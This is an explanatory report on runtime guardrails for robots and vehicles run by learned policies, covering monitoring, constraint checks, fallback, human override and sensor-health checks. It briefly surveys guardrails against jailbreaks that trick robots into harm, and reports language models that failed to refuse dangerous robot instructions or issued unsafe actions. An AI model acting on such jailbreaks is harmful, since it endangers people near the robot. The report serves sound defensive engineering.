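# Runtime guardrails for robots and vehicles run by learned policies: monitoring, constraint checking, fallback and human override

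## What a runtime guardrail is and where it sits

A runtime guardrail is a mechanism that monitors a robot or vehicle while it runs and can change, stop or replace its actions. It sits outside the policy, the learned model that turns observations and a goal into actions. Engineers traditionally built robots from separate modules for perception, planning and control, each of which they could inspect. A learned policy does much of that work inside one neural network, and nobody can list in advance all the situations in which its output will be wrong. A guardrail is meant to catch some of the wrong outputs before they reach the motors.

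Many robot policies today are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats RT-2, a 2023 model that handled robot actions as extra words in a language model's vocabulary, as the turning point. Most VLA models learn by imitation. Developers record people steering a robot through tasks, then train the network to assign a high probability to whatever the person did next. This objective contains no term for harm. If no recording includes a child in the aisle, the model has no example to imitate when a child appears.

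The word "runtime" separates a guardrail from safety training and pre-deployment testing, which both end before the robot starts work. A guardrail deals with each action as the policy proposes it, under the conditions at that moment. It is external, meaning that the policy cannot switch it off or bypass it. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this part of their definition by requiring every plan or command to pass through the guardrail before it reaches the hardware. They add that the guardrail should share neither parameters nor training objectives with the model it guards.

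### One cycle of the control loop

Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on runtime checks, gives the example of a wheeled robot in a warehouse aisle. An operator tells the robot to move to a particular pallet, and its policy proposes to drive there at 1.2 metres per second, a relaxed walking pace. Several stages lie between the operator's instruction and the wheels turning.

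First the sensors provide camera images, wheel rotation, and perhaps distances from a laser scanner. Software combines these into a state estimate, which describes the system and its surroundings. For the warehouse robot, this includes its own position, the free space ahead, and a map of permitted and restricted zones. The estimate can differ from the true state, for example when a sensor drifts, boxes hide part of the aisle, or the map is an hour old.

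The policy then receives the images, the instruction and often some of the state estimate. In many systems, a large, slow language model chooses the steps (go round the rack, then approach the pallet from the left), and a faster policy turns each step into motion. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Helix, a humanoid control system from Figure AI that pairs a slow vision-language model with a policy that runs 200 times a second. The fast policy usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motions that the robot executes before it queries the policy again.

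Motors need finer instructions than the policy produces. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy for a UR3 laboratory arm produces 25 actions a second, but the arm's controller takes 125 commands a second, so ordinary software splits each 40-millisecond action into five smaller steps. The low-level controller turns those steps into motor movement, the sensors record the result, and the cycle starts again. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes this split between slow policies and fast controllers as typical of real robots.

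While a chunk runs, the policy cannot respond to anything new. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event. If the policy needs 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk and the robot needs one second to execute it, an event just before the camera snapshot gets a response after 0.1 seconds. If the event comes just after the snapshot, the robot first waits for the chunk, executes all of it, takes a new picture and computes again, which takes 1.2 seconds. Events occur at random times, so the average is 0.65 seconds. Computing the next chunk while the current one still runs removes the pauses, but it shortens the average by only half the computing time, or 0.05 seconds. A guardrail meant to catch a person stepping into the aisle therefore has to read the sensors itself, at a faster rate than the policy does.

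An outside mechanism can attach to this loop in several places, and the place determines what it can do.

| Point in the loop | What a guardrail can read there | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and state estimate | A blocked camera, an old map, readings that disagree | Warn the later checks |
| Plan | The route and its purpose | Reject the route or ask for another |
| Action chunk | The proposed speed and direction | Slow, shorten or refuse the motion |
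| Low-level controller and motors | Actual speed and force | Brake or cut the power |

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) implements the check on action chunks in an open-source framework for testing robots. The framework passes each chunk to an "action manager", which decides after every motion whether to run the next one or query the policy again. Before each motion, a series of small programs called guards can alter it, or reject it and end the trial. One guard trims any command to open the gripper wider than the hardware allows, and another limits how far the robot may travel in one motion.

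### Four functions and five decisions

A guardrail has four functions, which published classification schemes often subdivide further. Monitoring estimates during operation whether something has gone wrong with the inputs, the policy or the task. Constraint checking tests a proposed action or plan against explicit limits or rules before the robot carries it out. Fallback is the behaviour that replaces the policy's action once the system can no longer rely on that action. Human override is a person's power to approve or correct the machine's actions, take over from it or stop it.

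The guardrail decides what to do with each action the policy proposes. In Or's formulation, this decision is a function, G(a, s, C, e), where a is the proposed action, s the state estimate, C the set of constraints in force (speed limits, closed zones), and e the evidence available at that moment, such as a warning that a camera has failed. The function has five possible values. If the policy commands the warehouse robot to drive at 1.2 metres per second, the guardrail can allow the command, modify it to a lower speed, block it, switch to a fallback such as a controlled stop, or refer the choice to a person. A high probability under the policy is not enough reason to allow an action, since the policy may favour that action because its information about the aisle is wrong.

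Blocking a command is enough by itself only when the machine is at rest. In simulated trials by Zhang and colleagues, software rejected any target outside the arm's range, the arm stayed where it was, and the model received an error message and tried again. A robot already rolling down an aisle cannot wait in place while the model tries again, so another command has to replace the one the guardrail blocks.

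A bad action can pass every check even when each check works as designed. In Or's scenario, a stale map or a pallet that hides part of the aisle makes the path look clearer than it is, and the policy proposes a shortcut. A filter for malicious instructions allows the request because it only asks the robot to go to a pallet. The low-level controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. Or calls this a silent failure because no program crashes and no alarm sounds. The system checks constraints but does not monitor the state estimate.

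### How physical action differs from text

A chatbot guardrail can check a finished answer before the user sees it and replace it with a refusal, which delays the response by a few seconds. A robot's surroundings keep changing during the check, and Li and colleagues point out that a correct intervention can come too late when there are only milliseconds to act.

A robot also cannot undo what it has done. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, choose the movements of simulated robot arms directly. In one trial it knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block. The same error with a surgical instrument could injure a patient. Mistakes may also stay hidden for a while. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, describe robots that misread a task early, complete several steps that each look competent,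 and fail only when they touch an object much later.

Stopping a robot can itself do harm. For most industrial machines, a safe stop means cutting the power. An arm bolted to the floor then brakes and stands still, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. Machine-safety standards assume that the unpowered state is the safe one, but a humanoid needs power and a working balance controller to stand still safely. In their test cell, a person who crosses a light curtain triggers a command for a Unitree G1 humanoid to halt on its feet. Established methods can quantify the reliability of everything up to when that command leaves the safety controller, but they do not yet cover the robot's reaction to it.

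In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" The answer depends on the robot's posture and motion when the button is pressed.

A stopped car can block traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over, blocking intersections, before Waymo suspended service across the city.

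Stopping when in doubt is a poor rule for a driverless taxi or a humanoid robot. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Its letter to developers cited vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes and others that blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

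### Safety inside the model and outside it

Training the policy to be safe, instead of adding a runtime filter, is appealing because a well-trained policy outputs a good action in the first place. A filter can refuse or trim a bad action, but the job may then remain undone.

There is evidence that such training works. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took runs in which an agent had broken a safety constraint, rewound the environment to the step at fault, had the agent propose a safe alternative, and trained it on the unsafe and safe actions as a pair. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the trained agent completed roughly ten times as many tasks safely as the untrained one. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a VLA model using an estimate, made from camera images, of the region where safe operation is still possible. The training rewards task progress inside that region and recovery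 near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this cut the accumulated safety cost by 57 per cent on average, and the success rate rose by 0.13 over SafeVLA, an earlier safety-trained model.

These gains are large, but a 57 per cent cut still leaves 43 per cent of the cost. When a trained policy errs, nothing checks its output before it reaches the motors. This is Kim, Chen and colleagues' main argument for an external layer. They argue that training improves typical behaviour, but catastrophic failures are rare in the training data, and a new hazard may be unlike anything in it. Engineers can also test and update a separate layer without retraining the policy.

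Experiments with general-purpose language models lend some support. Leet and colleagues gave six of them control of a two-armed robot and four dangerous instructions, with 20 trials of each. Four models refused to stab a baby doll in most of their trials. The other instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, and a lithium power bank in a pot of water, and no model refused any of these more than once. Most safety training for such models takes place in virtual settings, so the result is evidence against relying on that training when a model controls a robot. It is weaker evidence against training robot policies specifically for safety.

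Even a policy that ranks first in testing needs a runtime guardrail. GPT-6 Astra finished above all 40 public policies on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with an average success rate of 22 per cent. Zhang and colleagues halted trials on real hardware because the model repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

External guardrails also have weaknesses. A filter on motor commands can prevent a collision, but it cannot recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model might recognise this, but it would be too slow to prevent the collision. *EMBGuard* (2026) argues for keeping safety reasoning separate from the task and presents a guardrail that screens an agent's next step for physical hazards. This guardrail works on written descriptions of actions, so it does not extend directly to the continuous motions of a VLA model.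 The paper also found that current multimodal models fixate on the most visible risks and therefore block safe actions. A guardrail that uses the same kind of model as the policy may also share the policy's errors, so it may not be fully independent.

Blocking a plan outright can create a hazard. Kim, Chen and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. Under a fixed rule against hot objects near children, the guardrail would reject the plan and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. They would instead have the guardrail raise the robot's minimum distance from the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slow the robot down and send it to a farther spot on the counter. It would reject the plan only if the robot could not keep that distance.

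## How the functions are classified

This report groups guardrails into four functions by what they do while the robot runs, regardless of their technique or place in the control loop. For example, a one-line speed limit and a large vision-language model that checks plans both count as constraint checking. The time scales in the table are rough because checking a plan may take a thousand times as long as checking a motor command.

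| Function | Purpose | Inputs | Output | Time scale | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Estimate whether the inputs, the policy or the task has gone wrong | Sensor readings, state estimate, the policy's recent outputs, task progress | A warning or a risk score | Tens of milliseconds to several seconds | Misses a slow drift, or raises so many false alarms that little work gets done |
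| Constraint checking | Keep a proposed action or plan within explicit limits and rules | The proposal, the state estimate, the constraints in force | Allow, modify or block | Milliseconds for a motor command, seconds for a plan | Approves a bad action because the state estimate is wrong or no rule covers the hazard |
| Fallback | Replace an action that the system no longer trusts | The state estimate and a trusted controller or manoeuvre | A different command, such as a controlled stop | Starts within a few control cycles, may last minutes | Starts too late, or is itself dangerous |
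| Human override | Let a person approve, correct, take over or stop | Alerts, camera views, what the person sees directly | An approval, a correction, a new command or a stop | About a second for an attentive bystander, minutes for a busy remote operator | The person notices too late or knows too little |

A monitor alone does not change the robot's motion. Researchers in formal verification also distinguish detection from intervention. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, in which runtime verification detects violations and runtime enforcement blocks or edits the unsafe action.

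### Roots in aviation and computing

Guardrails of this kind are older than learned robot policies, and aviation engineers call them runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a near-crash over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the recorded cockpit warnings or to the instructor, who was flying nearby and radioed three orders to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

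The cockpit warning was monitoring, the test for an imminent crash was a constraint check, and the pull-up was a fallback. The instructor's calls were an attempt at human override, but they could only work if the pilot responded, and the pilot was unconscious. Runtime assurance allows a person to take over from a machine, as in human override of a robot, or a machine to take over from a person, as happened here. The "primary controller" it guards may be a person, a conventional program or a learned policy, and the mechanism handles commands from all three in the same way.

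Hobbs and colleagues describe that mechanism as a function that takes the current state and the primary controller's desired command, and returns the command the machine will receive. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as close as possible to the desired command. The approach appeals in aviation because it may help with certification. Regulators want evidence about any failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours, which engineers usually cannot supply for a large neural network but may be able to supply for a small mechanism around it. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) therefore offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. In a paper on the thinking behind the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues record that its title still covered only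 unmanned aircraft while it was under revision.

A separate approach began in data centres. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Kephart and Chess worried that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer. They proposed pairing each database, server or printer with an "autonomic manager" that would monitor it, analyse the readings, plan a response and execute it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The four stages of this cycle don't match the four guardrail functions. Constraint checking has no stage of its own, and neither does human override, since the aim was to free administrators from routine decisions. Errors are also easier to undo in software than in robots. In Kephart and Chess's example, an accounting system that fails its tests after an upgrade goes back to the old version.

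### Four published schemes

Or divides guardrails into seven functions, each of which answers a question about the proposed action:

- Semantic validity: does the request fit the task, the person's intent and the rules against misuse?
- State validity: is the state estimate reliable enough for this particular action?
- Physical feasibility: can the machine do it within its limits on speed, load and reach?
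- Spatial and operational validity: is it allowed in this zone and at this phase of the job?
- Temporal validity: will it stay safe over the next few seconds, as well as at this instant?
- Fallback authority: if the answer is no, what replaces the action?
- Auditability: can investigators reconstruct the decision afterwards?

The seven functions come from a literature review by the founder and chief executive of the company STATE16, written under that affiliation. The review argues that robots need an independent authorisation layer but does not test one, so the functions are a proposal for organising the field.

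Four of Or's seven functions are mostly constraint checking, divided by the kind of limit they check. The division is useful because different limits need different evidence. For example, a map of closed zones cannot be used to check whether a gripper can bear a load. Among the other functions, state validity concerns the evidence for an action, fallback authority supplies a different action, and auditability concerns the record left afterward.

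Kim, Chen and colleagues classify the functions by their place in the pipeline. A monitoring layer reads the outputs of perception, planning and control and turns them into risk signals. A "decision gate" then screens plans, and an "action gate" restricts the commands sent to the motors. They separate the two gates because failures arise on different time scales. A misread instruction is best caught before the robot starts moving, whereas a sensible plan can become unsafe during execution if something bumps the arm or the state estimate drifts.

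Kim, Chen and colleagues' monitoring layer also flags breaches of joint limits and collision margins, which the four-function scheme classes as constraint checks. They separate assessing a risk from acting on it, so the test sits in one layer and the correction in another. The four-function scheme keeps a test and its immediate correction together because a speed limiter that compares two numbers and returns the smaller one does both in a single step.

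*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) organises the functions around authority. A planning agent may only request skills such as navigating or grasping, and a separate governance layer decides whether each request goes ahead. Admission determines whether the skill may be used at all in this environment. The policy check (here "policy" means a set of rules, not a learned model) can allow the request, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. Execution monitoring tracks the skill as it runs. Intervention can let it continue, pause it, stop it, roll back to an earlier safe state or hand over control.

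Qin and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot fetching an object from a room it shares with people. Admission accepts the grasping skill, and the policy check lowers its force and speed. Monitoring then detects a person close to the robot, and intervention pauses the arm and puts it under human supervision until the person has moved away. They also prove that no request can reach the hardware without passing admission and the policy check. The proof assumes that the hardware accepts commands only from the governance layer, so engineers have to make sure that it does.

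Human override is one of the six software components, with five modes ranging from compulsory approval to review after the event. But it is not one of the four governance functions, where it appears only as an outcome, "escalate" or "handover". This classification suits a machine that detects its own problem and requests human help, but gives less prominence to a person who sees the problem first and presses the stop button.

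*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower class of guardrails, those meant to stop jailbreaks, which are instructions crafted to trick a robot into doing harm. It sorts 15 such guardrails along four separate axes: the pipeline stage at which the guardrail intervenes, how it decides, whether it uses images as well as text, and whether it sends a rejected plan back for another try. Eleven decide with a learned model, three with explicit rules, and one through a debate among several language-model agents. Only two intervene at what the paper calls the control stage. The simulated household agent in the paper's tests acts through 17 ready-made skills, so a control-stage guardrail there approves or rejects whole skills and does not check motor commands.

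All 15 are constraint checkers in the four-function scheme. That scope suits a paper about jailbreaks, and the axes help anyone choosing between products, since no guardrail was best in every setting tested. But the paper's classification leaves out monitoring, fallback and human override, so it doesn't cover most kinds of robot guardrail.

| | Or | Kim, Chen and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
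|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by | The question asked | Place in the pipeline | Authority over execution | Stage, technique, input type, replanning |
| Monitoring | State validity | Most of the monitoring layer | Execution monitoring | None |
| Constraint checking | Semantic, physical, and spatial and operational validity; most of temporal validity | Both gates, plus the limit checks in the monitoring layer | Admission and policy check | All 15 guardrails |
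| Fallback | Fallback authority | No separate part | Pause, stop and rollback | None |
| Human override | Referral to a person, under fallback authority | The decision gate's request for clarification | "Escalate" and "handover" | None |
| Outside the four | Auditability | None | Audit log | None |

The fallback row has gaps because replanning gives the same planner another try without supplying a command for the meantime.

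Other publications use categories closer to the four functions. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists constraints, monitors and fallbacks as the components of a humanoid's guardrails, and adds pause and shutdown controls that the robot must not resist. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors, constraints that limit the learned controller's authority, shields that modify its actions and a switch that transfers control to a verified controller. These cover monitoring, constraint checking and fallback, with constraint checking split into constraints and shields.

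*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) classifies functions by software component and places monitoring, recovery and safety rules inside the agent. It defines an agent as a foundation model, its body and all the software that runs it, so a guardrail can be inside the agent and still outside the policy. The paper therefore differs from the view that guardrails are external mostly in where it draws the boundary of the agent. Safety depends on whether the policy can bypass the guardrail.

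### Hard cases

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one, so it checks and acts in a single step. Sources differ in how they use the related terms. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) separates shielding, which changes a command as little as possible, from runtime assurance, which switches to a verified controller. Hobbs and colleagues put both under runtime assurance.

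The source of the final command usually distinguishes a constraint checker from a fallback. If a filter reduces a warehouse robot's speed from 1.2 metres per second to 0.7, the policy is still in control, and the filter is a constraint checker. If a separate braking routine takes control, that is fallback. The distinction is less clear when a filter reduces the speed to zero, because it stops the robot just as a braking routine would. It then helps to consider when the policy regains control. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the backup controller stays in charge until some release condition holds, and "unlatched" if the primary controller resumes as soon as the system is safe again. A filter that reduces one command and passes the next unchanged behaves like an unlatched fallback, so the choice of label hardly matters for such a device.

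Constraint checks and fallbacks are also linked more deeply, because a good check depends on what the fallback can do. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but nothing can prevent the crash. A check of only the present moment would approve this state. A better check tests whether the fallback could still succeed, so it needs a model of the fallback, including how hard the car can brake. Some systems simulate the backup manoeuvre on every cycle and let the primary controller continue only while the simulation ends safely. Replacing the brakes on such a machine therefore also changes its constraint checker.

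One of Or's examples involves both monitoring and constraint checking. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs a quarter of a second to react and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. It covers 0.3 metres before braking and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a 0.2-metre margin it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If an obstructed view leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can rely on, the guardrail should block the motion, even if the map shows an empty aisle. Monitoring determines that only 0.8 metres are reliable, and constraint checking compares that distance with the required 0.95 metres. One program may well do both, but the two steps fail for different reasons and need different tests.

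A robot that asks for help uses monitoring, fallback and human override. In Kim, Chen and colleagues' design, the decision gate can respond to a doubtful plan by asking the user what they meant. Detecting the doubt is monitoring, and the user's answer is human override. In between, the robot has to wait in some place and posture, perhaps with something hot in its gripper, and this waiting is fallback. Waymo's robotaxis ran into trouble while waiting for help during the San Francisco power cut. A designer who classifies asking for help only as human override may never design how the robot waits. Pressing an emergency stop button is also human override, while whatever the machine then does to stop is fallback.

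Record-keeping does not prevent harm by itself. Or's review nevertheless includes auditability among the seven functions, and its formula authorises an action only if every required component is satisfied. Taken literally, this means a robot would have to stop if the disk holding its log filled up. That might be reasonable for a surgical robot that has not yet started, but it would be reckless for a car in the middle of a junction. Qin and colleagues treat the log as a supporting component, which seems the better choice. They use it to adjust operation, for instance by changing alarm thresholds, but any protection then comes from the adjusted alarm.

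Some guardrails fit none of the four functions. One is BYOVLA, which alters the camera image before the policy receives it, so that the policy copes better with visual distractions. At that point there is no proposed action to test or replace, and no person is involved. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists BYOVLA under action-level monitoring, correction and recovery, which it groups as one area of defence. Another of its examples, SafeDec, restricts what the policy can output while the policy is still composing its action, which is close enough to constraint checking to go under that heading.

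### What a designer gains

The four functions are distinct jobs, but one program can do several of them. They cover ways of judging, changing or replacing the policy's actions, but leave out both the records that let people fix the system later and ways of improving what the policy sees.

Even so, they are useful as a checklist. Qin and colleagues compared six earlier approaches with their own along eight dimensions. In their assessment, all six check actions against rules at least partly, but only the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one, supports recovery. None has a full interface for human override. The comparison may favor their own system, because they chose the dimensions and gave it full marks on every one. Some of the six approaches were also never meant for robots. Still, it is plausible that recovery and human override get less attention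 than rule checking. Rules are the easiest part of a guardrail to write and test, and a team that has written good ones can easily assume the guardrail is complete.

Treating the functions separately also changes what engineers measure. *RESCUE* (2026) used 128,340 alternative continuations of 1,562 VLA policy runs to find out when acting on an alarm would have helped. Whether a run could be rescued depended on which intervention was available. Some monitors that scored well on the usual measures of detection and timing did more harm than good once the downsides of false alarms and interventions were included. Measuring only the monitor will not reveal this harm, and measuring only the combined system may reveal it without showing whether the alarm or the response needs fixing.

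Separating the functions lets developers update them separately, which is useful because learned policies often change. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that, if the safety argument rests on a gate between an unverified policy and the hardware, developers can retrain or replace the policy without making the argument again. According to the paper, this holds only under certain conditions, and a widely used way of certifying such gates violates them. A new policy may also take the robot into situations where the unchanged monitor was never tested. An engineer therefore still has to check which assumptions about the old policy are built into the parts that stay.

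## Monitoring whether the state estimate can be trusted

A constraint check compares an action with the state estimate, so an error in the estimate can let a dangerous action pass, as happened with the warehouse robot's stale map. State-validity checks look for such errors before the robot acts on them.

Or formally defines the failure that these checks should prevent. Let M equal 1 if the guardrail would authorise the action given the true state of the world, and 0 otherwise. Let V equal 1 if the evidence is good enough to act on, and 0 otherwise. A silent failure occurs when the guardrail authorises an action even though M = 0 or V = 0.

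The condition on V covers cases where the robot is safe only by luck. If mud covers the camera and the aisle is empty, driving on still counts as a silent failure, because the robot had no good evidence that the aisle was empty. The condition also makes the definition usable in practice, because a guardrail can estimate V while the robot runs but cannot compute M, which requires the true state.

The definition leaves out some accidents. M depends on the constraints engineers wrote, so if the evidence was sound, an action that injures someone in a way no constraint covers does not count as a silent failure.

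### Sensor health and the age of data

A sensor-health check tests whether a sensor's readings and internal diagnostics, such as temperature and error codes, are within limits. For example, an image should have some minimum sharpness, and a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) should return roughly its usual number of points.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination. Its accompanying software adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded sensor data so that developers can test their monitors. Public datasets of bad driving conditions deal mostly with weather, so a monitor trained on them may have had no examples of a failing laser or a firmware error. Calibration faults are especially easy to miss. A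 camera knocked a few degrees sideways still produces sharp images, but every object in them appears in the wrong place.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead, so much can depend on whether it detects degraded camera performance. The driver must supervise the system. Tesla added software to detect this degradation when it began phasing out radar in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

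NHTSA (2026) then opened a fuller engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly. It asked how long the system takes to recognise glare, fog or dust once it comes into view, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. Any developer of a health check should be able to answer both questions. A check that takes ten seconds to recognise fog may score well on recorded images and still be useless to a driver.

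The age check is simpler. It subtracts the time a sensor took a reading from the current time and rejects the reading if the difference exceeds a limit. A reading that is half a second old may be acceptable for locating a shelf, but a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in that time.

This check depends on accurate timestamps. A faulty camera driver may keep sending the same image with a fresh timestamp each time. Comparing successive images can reveal this, because electronic noise makes two live images differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves. If the sensors' clocks are not synchronised, the camera and lidar readings each look recent but come from different moments.

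### Agreement between sensors and over time

Radar and cameras work on different physical principles, so they seldom make the same mistake. An agreement check compares their measurements of the same quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

The alarm does not identify the faulty sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using recent history to find it. A small model predicts the current scene from earlier scenes and the vehicle's own motion. If the camera data do not match the prediction but the radar data do, the camera is more likely to be faulty.

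Voting is another option when more than two estimates are available. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which several different AI models each list the objects around a car, and a voter drops any model whose list differs strongly from the others. A separate monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program without AI, which groups lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians.

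Voting works only when most of the models are right. Kim, Chen and colleagues warn that models from different developers may share training data and therefore make the same errors, so the majority can outvote the one correct model. The simpler program avoids that problem, but it needs a working lidar, which the AI models may also be using.

Weather can also disable several sensors together. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected faults into Apollo, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar. Rain on both the camera lens and the lidar led to an average of 38.7 safety violations, compared with 0.5 for a change in lens brightness. But one lidar fault averaged 51 violations with no camera fault, so a working camera did not make up for a broken lidar. Engineers should therefore test whether one sensor can replace another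 before they count the pair as redundant.

A physical-consistency check compares each new sensor reading with the reading predicted from the last state estimate and the machine's known motion. The difference is called the residual. If a robot was rolling at 1.2 metres per second and its measured position jumps by three metres in a tenth of a second, the residual is large, and the reading or the estimate is wrong.

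*Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) monitors residuals in an autonomous racing car. A large residual on any channel puts the car into a degraded mode. If the residuals for satellite and lidar positioning both exceed a higher, critical threshold at the same time, the car makes an emergency stop. Requiring both makes sense on a racetrack, because an emergency stop is itself risky and the car may still be able to locate itself when one position source fails.

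This check can miss slow sensor drift because each prediction starts from the previous estimate, which already includes some of the sensor's error. If a position sensor drifts by a centimetre a second, the estimate may drift with it, keeping the residual small while the error in the estimated position grows.

### Out-of-distribution scores on images

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data. Neural networks tend to do worse on such inputs, so a monitor can score how unusual each camera image is and reject the most unusual ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple score of this kind on software that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

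Their monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. During development, it fits a curve to the distribution of each property over the training images and marks off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. During flight, it rejects an image if any of the four values is in its extreme range. It could easily miss an unfamiliar object on the runway in good light, because the object may hardly change these values.

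Dario and colleagues trained a runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 runways it had not seen. Under a strict standard for locating the runway, the detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of the test images. The team also tried a monitor that checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the planned approach, and another that looks for unusual activity inside the detector's network.

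| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Activity inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column, which follows from the two before it, shows that the image-property score caught only slightly more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. About 21 per cent of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 20 per cent of all the images. Together the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they also rejected almost two in five of the images that the detector had handled correctly.

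The score did better on images that the team had deliberately damaged. With heavy electronic noise, the detector failed on 81.6 per cent of images and the monitor rejected all of them. The thickest simulated fog was also unusual enough for the monitor to reject nearly all images, but the detector still handled 70.7 per cent of them correctly.

Dario and colleagues consider such rejections acceptable because these conditions are rare in practice. That may be reasonable for a landing system intended only for clear daylight, but a delivery robot that stops whenever it meets fog will be stuck for hours at a time. The monitor also missed some harmful image damage. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the detector failed on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0 per cent.

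More elaborate scores use the network's internal features, which capture more of an image's content than brightness or edges do. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the training data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested this and other scores on a real robot arm running π0.5, a VLA model that succeeded in just over 60 per cent of its attempts.

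The test was whether a high distance predicted a failed attempt. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was highest on kitchen tasks familiar to the detector and lowest on kitchen tasks new to it. The distance therefore helps somewhat in predicting failure, but least on new tasks, where a novelty detector should be most useful. Detectors built to predict task failure need more than a measure of novelty.

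Novelty scores also overlook errors on familiar-looking inputs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied an object detector that found 64.3 per cent of the people in everyday photographs. They then screened out suspicious photographs using three standard novelty scores, each set to a 5 per cent false alarm rate. In the photographs that remained, the detector found between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent of the people, so screening barely raised the detection rate.

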